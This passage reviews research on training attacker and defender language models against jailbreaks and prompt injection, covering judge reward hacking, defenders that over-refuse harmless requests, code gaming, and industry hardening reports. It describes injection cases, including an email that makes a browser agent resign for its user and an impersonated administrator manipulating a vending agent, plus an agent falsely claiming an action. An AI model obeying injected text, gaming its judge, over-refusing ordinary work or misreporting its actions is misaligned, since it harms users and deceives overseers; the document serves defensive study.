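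Their countermeasure sets the prompt score to zero if the attacker's text contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists. This rule would miss an answer written in ordinary paragraphs and would wrongly penalize a legitimate attack that contains a list. It also does not change the attack score. Their ablation study removes other parts of the system but not this rule, so it doesn't show how often the rule prevents the problem.

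AdvGame's swapped goals are meant to discourage the attacker from provoking gibberish, but this remains a theoretical concern because Paulus and colleagues didn't train a zero-sum version to see whether it appeared. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both have zero-sum core rewards and produced usable defenders, although their attackers have some incentive to provoke gibberish. In MAGIC, if the judge labels a garbled reply to a harmful request as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker's core reward is −0.5, which is better than the −1.5 for a refusal but much worse than the +1.5 for a harmful answer. A zero-sum version of AdvGame could create a stronger incentive, because its judge puts unreadable text and harmful answers in the same lowest band.

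### Defenders that refuse too much or change language

If the reward measures only harm, a defender can score well by refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues tested a defender from LifelongSA, a system in which separate attacker and defender models take turns learning from outputs that pass a filter. It gave harmful replies to 0.1% of WildJailbreak's attacks, but it answered only 11.2% of the disguised harmless requests. It scored 4.4 on ArenaHard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult questions. AdvGame's Llama defender, trained from a slightly newer version of the same model, scored 41.0.

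The usual countermeasure is to include harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them. All four of the main co-training systems do this, but it doesn't always work. AdvGame's GRPO version, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, had some of the lowest attack success rates in the paper: 1.5% on WildJailbreak, 0.3% on DAN and 9.4% under GCG. But it answered only 45.6% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. It still answered 80.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are short and undisguised, compared with 84.4% for the original model. A developer who checked over-refusal only with XSTest would have missed most of the increase in refusals.

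This defender lost reward whenever it refused a harmless request in training, so its over-refusal isn't a simple case of reward hacking. Paulus and colleagues attribute the milder over-refusal in their main version to a weak Llama attacker, and the same explanation could apply here. If so, the reward was right, but the training prompts included too few harmless requests convincingly disguised as harmful ones.

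A defender could also reply in a language that the judge reads badly. AdvGRPO's rule against replies in non-Latin alphabets is meant to prevent this, though Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report seeing a defender do this. The rule is easy to apply, but it can't detect a switch to French or Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet. It would also penalize a good refusal in Chinese if the attacker had translated an English request into Chinese. Checking whether the reply and the prompt are in the same language would handle both cases better.

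### Grading replies singly or in pairs

The best evidence on how the judge affects training comes from AdvGame. Its normal judge grades two replies together, each out of 10, and prefers the one with the higher grade. In an ablation, Paulus and colleagues had the judge grade each reply in a separate call and then compared the grades. Training still used DPO, which takes into account only which reply won and which lost, not their grades.

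The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better, while higher is better on ArenaHard.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO, replies graded together | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO, replies graded singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
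| GRPO, replies graded singly | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

Grading replies one at a time tripled the HarmBench rate, more than tripled the WildJailbreak rate and doubled the DAN rate. But this version had higher validation rewards during training for both the attacker and the defender, so a developer who chose between the two runs by their reward curves would have picked the weaker defender.

These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If AdvGame varied as much from run to run as AdvGRPO does, the WildJailbreak gap of 22.3 points would be about three standard deviations of the difference between two runs, and the DAN gap only about 1.3 standard deviations.

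Paulus and colleagues conclude that grading replies one at a time makes reward hacking easier. The higher reward curves are weak evidence for this because, as they note, each curve comes from a different judge. A judge might simply give higher scores when it sees only one reply.

Noise could also explain much of the result. Suppose one reply deserves an 8 and the other a 7, and the judge's strictness varies between calls with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge grades the replies in separate calls, it ranks them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If it grades them together and three-quarters of the error variance is common to both grades, this falls to about 8%. The extra wrong preferences from separate grading would produce a weaker defender even if neither model had learned to exploit the judge.

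Having both kinds of judge grade saved replies from both runs could separate the explanations. If the defender trained on single grades had learned to exploit them, its replies would get better single grades than the other defender's but lose in side-by-side comparisons. If noise were the only cause, its replies would tend to do worse under both judges. People could then read the replies on which the judges disagreed.

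Two other experiments complicate the case for pairwise comparisons. Paulus and colleagues also tried a pairwise judge with GRPO, converting its preferences into scores. Safety improved, but usefulness fell noticeably, so they used single grades for the GRPO results in their main tables. Those tables therefore compare DPO and GRPO under different judges. When both use single grades, they do about equally well on HarmBench, GRPO does better on WildJailbreak, and DPO does better on DAN, so much of DPO's apparent advantage may come from the judge.

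In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge gave higher rewards. They see this as a possible sign of reward hacking, but the curves would look the same if the smaller judge just scored more leniently.

Paulus and colleagues say they are "not claiming that this universally holds" and suggest that better reward models might partly solve the problem. AdvGRPO's results support that caution. Its judge, GPT-4.1, grades each reply individually on several criteria, and HarmBench attacks succeeded against its defenders only 4.9% of the time on average. A strong judge with a detailed rubric may make individual grades good enough, although AdvGRPO's defenders did less well on WildJailbreak and DAN.

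### Whether Self-RedTeam's gains depend on its judge

WildGuard supplies Self-RedTeam's rewards and scores many of its tests. If a defender learned to produce harmful replies that WildGuard misses, those tests would count the replies as safe. Liu and colleagues recognise this and give three arguments that their gains are real.

They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Compared with the version trained on WildGuard's labels, the new defender did better on eight of 11 tests, with the WildJailbreak rate falling from 48.9% to 44.1%. Its score on one test was unchanged, and its compliance on the two tests of harmless requests fell by 0.3 and 1.1 points.

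This is good evidence against a trick that fools only WildGuard, since training on Qwen3Guard's labels wouldn't reward one, but it doesn't rule out a trick that fools both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a human audit in which judges were right on only 17–30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Suppose a defender gives 100 harmful replies that its training judge misses. A second judge with independent errors and a 90% catch rate would find 90 of them, but one that did no better than the audited judges would find only 17 to 30.

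Their second argument is that attack success also fell when separate judges scored the adaptive attacks. HarmBench's classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored the multi-turn attack X-Teaming. This is stronger evidence against some ways of fooling a judge than others. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after harmful replies, WildGuard missed all of them and HarmBench's classifier missed only 12%. If Self-RedTeam's defender had mainly learned to pad harmful answers like this, HarmBench's classifier would probably have caught it. But both judges missed more harm when the replies were written as stories, so the PAIR and AutoDAN results are weaker evidence that the defender hadn't learned to do that.

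The third argument from Liu and colleagues is that Self-RedTeam improves on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, which they say use predefined labels instead of a guard model. Their results include one exception, the Llama model's refusal rate on StrongREJECT's harmful prompts, which fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Even with predefined labels, something still has to decide whether the reply was a refusal, because the labels record only whether the prompt is harmful. Wen and colleagues use a judge model to classify each answer, in a pipeline that they say strictly follows Liu and colleagues' implementation. Refusals are easier to recognise than harm, so the results are probably less sensitive to the judge, but they still depend on it.

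The DAN result is also the least secure when other teams test the released 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.0 | 22.2 | 43% |
| Wen and colleagues, with Qwen3Guard | 32.7 | 32.3 | 1% |
| Paulus and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 36.3 | 36.3 | None |

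The released model may differ from the one in the paper, and La Malfa and colleagues did find a drop on DAN from 61.3% to 42.3%. But two teams using different judges found essentially no improvement on a test that Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that their results don't depend on the judge.

The same two teams did confirm large gains on WildJailbreak and HarmBench. These tests are stronger evidence than any of the three arguments, because both the judge and the testers were different. Self-RedTeam's gains are therefore unlikely to be mostly an artefact of WildGuard, though Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o could share some of its blind spots.

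### When the same judge trains and tests

MAGIC is more exposed to this problem. Qwen3Guard supplies the rewards and also scores the main tests of the Qwen defenders. Wen and colleagues did use GPT-4o for a separate set of attacks on HarmBench, which included the plain requests with no disguise. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, this gives two sets of attack success rates on plain HarmBench requests:

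| Defender | Scored by Qwen3Guard, % | Scored by GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The two judges nearly agree about the original model, but after MAGIC's training, GPT-4o flags about 43 failures in 320 requests and Qwen3Guard flags about 6. At first sight, this looks like a clear case of a defender exploiting its judge.

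Self-RedTeam's row makes that explanation doubtful. Its defender also looks much worse under GPT-4o, with about 62 failures instead of 15, even though it was trained with WildGuard and so couldn't have learned Qwen3Guard's weaknesses. GPT-4o isn't always so strict. When Paulus and colleagues used it to score Self-RedTeam on HarmBench's plain requests, they got a rate of 3.8%, close to Qwen3Guard's figure. So the gap may come mostly from how Wen and colleagues ran the two tests. In the main tests, for instance, they cut each answer to 512 tokens before the judge scored it, which would hide any harm that came later.

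MAGIC's Llama results are more reassuring. MAGIC appears to have scored the Llama models with WildGuard, which was not used in its training, to allow comparison with Self-RedTeam's published figures. Training lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 65.9% to 14.7% and the DAN rate from 51.7% to 5.0%, while the defender still answered 96.8% of disguised harmless requests. Exploiting Qwen3Guard can't easily explain, on its own, improvements this large under a different judge.

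Rescoring the Qwen defenders' saved replies with both judges would remove the differences in set-up. That would mean rescoring 320 replies per defender, few enough for people to read as well.

### Auditing the reward during training

Most countermeasures so far target a known trick, so the designer has to think of the trick first. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to find tricks and another to detect them. They tested the method on reward models for general usefulness and coding, not on judges of harm.

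Their "hacker" is a language model that tries to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Their "auditor" is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a reply is genuinely good. The hacker earns

$$R + \lambda \log A,$$

with a drift penalty as usual. The logarithm is close to zero when the auditor trusts the reply and strongly negative when it doesn't, so the hacker looks for replies that fool both the reward model and the auditor.

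Not every high-scoring reply is a trick, so the auditor needs a way to choose its negative examples. For each prompt there is a reply that people preferred and one that they rejected. Beigi and colleagues calculate

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the hacker's reply outscores the preferred reply, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores. $C$ measures whether moving from the rejected reply to the hacker's reply changes the activations in the same direction as moving to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's replies score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, then $G = 0.5$. With $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 0.4. A high $S$ means the hacker's reply outscored the preferred reply but changed the activations in a different direction.

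After this contest, the auditor stays fixed while an ordinary model trains on the reward

$$R \times A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a reply that the auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one that it rates 0.21 keeps about 4%. In one test, those were the auditor's average ratings for genuine replies and for tricks, which the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, rated the two groups 0.78 and 0.34, so the activations contained useful information that the reward model's score left out.

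The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the hacker's replies | Training with the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
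| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Reply length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Coding problems solved, % | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy and extra length with almost no loss of usefulness. It was less successful with code gaming, which remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's replies also helped, but less than the auditor did, so the auditor's improvement doesn't come only from examples of the tricks.

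A developer would have to change the method before using it in co-training, particularly if the judge gives yes-or-no labels. If such a judge mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, the reply gets the same top score as a truly safe reply, so $G$ is zero and the filter discards the example that the auditor needs. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its labels might solve this.

The auditor also needs the judge's activations. These are available for open models such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, but an outside developer who uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, as AdvGRPO does, can't get them. An auditor trained in another domain would be a poor substitute. When Beigi and colleagues trained the auditor on sycophancy or length and tested it on code gaming, it ranked a genuine reply above a trick only 55–58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An auditor for harm would probably need its own training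 examples, with people checking which replies judged safe are actually harmful.

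## What developers report from deployed systems

The controlled comparisons used small research models, but some companies have described how they harden products in public use. Most of these accounts concern agents, models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor. The main threat to an agent is prompt injection. Developers can often check what the agent did instead of relying on a judge's opinion of what it wrote.

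### A learned attacker for a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against this agent. The model can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can then revise and retest the draft several times. Outsiders never see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

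Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with people or in outside reports. In one case, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

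OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best current attacker, prioritizing attacks that still work. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the new version was.

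### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger effort in a paper, *GPT-Red*, and a company post. The researchers turned ordinary training tasks for agents into exercises for the attacker. The defender works on a task, such as making slides from market reports, until it is about to read something from an outside source. The attacker edits that one item, and the defender carries on. OpenAI already had such tasks for browsing, email, coding and other uses, so the attacker practised in a wide range of situations. The attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

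OpenAI seems not to have trained GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 itself. It first trained GPT-Red against other models, including versions up to GPT-5.5, and then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was therefore trained against a frozen attacker, though one that had already been trained against strong models. The attacker does adapt between releases, because OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier models.

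OpenAI reports in its post on *GPT-Red* that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases in the competition scenarios described earlier, compared with 13% for people. Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tests. The researchers also gave both models ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

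OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three versions of the defender: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Direct injections by GPT-Red, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives higher average success rates for indirect injections, which arrive in web pages, files or tool outputs: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts on Sol were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 direct attempts or about 18 indirect ones for an even chance of at least one success.

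OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its capabilities from real attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outside teams from repeating the measurements or trying GPT-Red on another company's model. OpenAI also reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and that normal capabilities did not suffer, but the post gives no scores for those tests. The scores would be useful because over-refusal often rose in the smaller experiments.

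### Defences around the model

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning against prompt injection. In a post on browser use that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5, it describes placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. It does not say whether people, a prompted model or a learned attacker wrote the injections.

Anthropic tested with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against the model alone and with two generations of safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers that scan untrusted content and steps that change the agent's behaviour when an attack is detected.

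| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Opus 4.5 was clearly more robust than the other models, but the improved safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards did better than Opus 4.5 without them. If a developer published only the final 1.4%, readers could not tell how much of that result came from training.

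These percentages are per attempt. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts with a 1.4% success rate would break about 76% of environments. The true share is probably lower, but the post doesn't report it.

Later results look even better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The true success rate on scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, so the headline overstates the evidence. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

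Google has similar layers of defence. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) argues that developers can't solve the problem once and move on. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google collects attacks from people and automated tools, expands them into synthetic examples, and retrains its classifiers on these. It also trains Gemini to ignore injected instructions. The summary mentions a 75% increase in data generation, but this measures how many examples Google can produce, not how well Gemini resists attacks.

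### Reading the result from the environment

Agents can be easier to score than chatbots. For example, suppose a user asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Ana accepting lunch on Friday. The test mailbox also contains a message telling any AI that reads it to forward the canteen menu to a test address. After the run, a short program checks whether the assistant sent the menu to that address and whether there is a draft to Ana.

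In this invented example, the attacker earns 1 if the menu was sent. The defender earns 1 only if the menu was not sent and the draft exists.

| What the assistant does | Menu sent to test address? | Draft to Ana? | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the reply and ignores the instruction | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Drafts the reply and forwards the menu | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
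| Does nothing | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Drafts the reply and claims to have forwarded the menu, but sends nothing | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Drafts the reply and prepares a message with the menu to the test address, but doesn't send it | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Drafts the reply and sends the menu to a different stranger | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

If the assistant falsely claims to have forwarded the menu, a judge that reads only its final message may count the attack as a success. The program checks the outbox and finds that nothing was sent. Excuses, apologies or a story around the reply can't change that result. This attacker has to get the message sent, unlike the one Beutel and colleagues trained. The second question also prevents the defender from scoring well by refusing to work.

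The last two rows show the weaknesses. An unsent message with the menu attached is one click away from a leak, but the program counts it as a complete success for the defender. The program also misses a real leak if the menu goes to a stranger at any address other than the one the designer listed. It would also miss a deleted calendar entry or a changed password. A designer can add checks for these, or compare the whole mailbox before and after the run, but then somebody has to decide which changes the user would have wanted.

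The score doesn't reflect severity either. If the attachment were a list of salaries, the attacker would still earn 1. A designer could give files different weights, but a person would have to judge what those weights should be, because the mailbox doesn't contain them. The program also doesn't check whether the draft to Ana is polite or even accepts the invitation. Checking that would probably require a language model, which would bring back some of the errors of text judges.

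### When attackers exploit the check

Programs can have loopholes too. In one exercise in *GPT-Red*, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked the reply for them. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program counted ordinary Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won although the defender had done nothing wrong. *GPT-Red* reports that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

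A language-model judge might make such a mistake only sometimes, but a faulty program makes it every time, so a learning attacker can rely on it for reward. The defender learns to avoid answering in Chinese. But a person who notices the mistake in a program can usually correct it exactly and rerun the check on saved results.

The attacker could also cheat by changing something a real outsider could not reach, such as the format of the defender's search tool. GPT-Red therefore gets no reward for an invalid attack. Programs and language models both check validity, so an agent's training may still depend on a language model's judgment even when the agent's actions are easy to verify.

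The researchers score jailbreaks by how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, because there is often no changed file or sent message to inspect. They reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Bullwinkel and colleagues address the same trick less directly, by reducing only the prompt score.

OpenAI still has trouble with text scores when it tests released models. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, OpenAI warns that its jailbreak test becomes especially hard with a large attack budget because both the defender and the grader must hold up in every scenario. It expects results to vary more at that budget and treats them as a rough guide.

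### From the simulator to real use

GPT-Red's clearest success outside training was against Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker practised on a simulated copy before attacking the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this partly by making its message look as though it came from an administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the post.

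This result comes from one agent with a close simulation available, so it doesn't give a general rate of transfer. Results can change substantially even when only the software around a model changes. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the same open-weight models inside two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Their judges examined the record of actions and the final state of the environment. On one benchmark, published attacks against Minimax-M2.7 succeeded in 53% of cases in Claude Code and 16% in Codex, while attacks against Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 37% of cases in Claude Code and 58% in Codex. Neither agent was safer in general, and a developer who tested a model in only one of them could badly misjudge how vulnerable it is in the other.

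Mao and colleagues also found that an attacker's success during its search can be a poor predictor of its success on new cases. They built an automated researcher that writes down why an attack should work before trying it. One component regularly reviews the findings for problems such as reward hacking. When they removed this component, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on new cases fell by 17.8 points. An attacker could therefore be learning tricks specific to its practice cases without this showing in its training curve.

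Another of their examples shows how harm can build up across actions. An attacker asks for six routine edits to a configuration file that together remove a security scan. A program that checks each edit separately would miss the attack, but one that checks at the end whether the scan still runs would catch it, if the designer had thought to include that check.

Simulated users can also differ from real ones. In the August tests, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm broke policy, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. But OpenAI saw no corresponding increase when it tried the model with real users. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the higher rate might apply to conversations that rarely happen. The online trial might also have been too small, or its measurements too coarse, to detect a rare problem. OpenAI planned to investigate the difference.

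OpenAI's prompt injection tests run GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios without the safeguards around the model, which should make the measured attack success rates higher than in a finished product, but the tests cover only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tries. As TechRepublic points out, the published percentages are not the chance of a real breach, which also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack and what the user has allowed the agent to do. Nobody has published how often agents encounter injections. If, for illustration, one task in 100,000 contained an injection as effective as those in the indirect tests, Sol would fail on about 0.4 tasks per million.

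### How much the learned attacker contributes

These accounts are good evidence that training a learned attacker is feasible at the scale of a large commercial model and that the attacker finds real failures. The Atlas and Vendy attacks worked on products or agents in use. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack in which text imitating a model's own reasoning takes control of the model. Other researchers independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so it was not specific to OpenAI's tests.

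It is much harder to tell how much the learned attacker improved the finished defender. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate the target model's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training on this type of attack probably explains much of the gain, but OpenAI also changed many other things over the several releases between the two models. It has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. It is also unclear which earlier model to compare GPT-5.6 with, because the paper says GPT-Red's predecessors were first used for GPT-5.2, while the company post says GPT-5.3.

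The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *GPT-Red* on a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on direct injections held back from training. This favours co-training more clearly than MAGIC's comparison with a frozen attacker did. However, *GPT-Red* reports only robustness for this experiment, so the gain could have come with more over-refusal. Training the learning attacker also took extra compute.

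The same paper suggests that the choice of defenders affects what an attacker learns. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat one strategy. In preliminary runs with a single defender that was also learning, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks too. Using many different defenders helped, which is easier for a company with a collection of earlier models than for a small research team.

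Low attack success rates alone are weak evidence that this method works. Anthropic reports similarly low rates without stating that it trained on attacks from a learned attacker, and much of its measured improvement in browser use came from safeguards outside the model. To isolate the attacker's contribution, a developer could make two copies of a production model before its injection training, then train one on GPT-Red's attacks and the other on the same number of attacks from a frozen GPT-5.5 with the same tools. Outside testers could then attack both copies without knowing which was which, and check how often each refused ordinary work.
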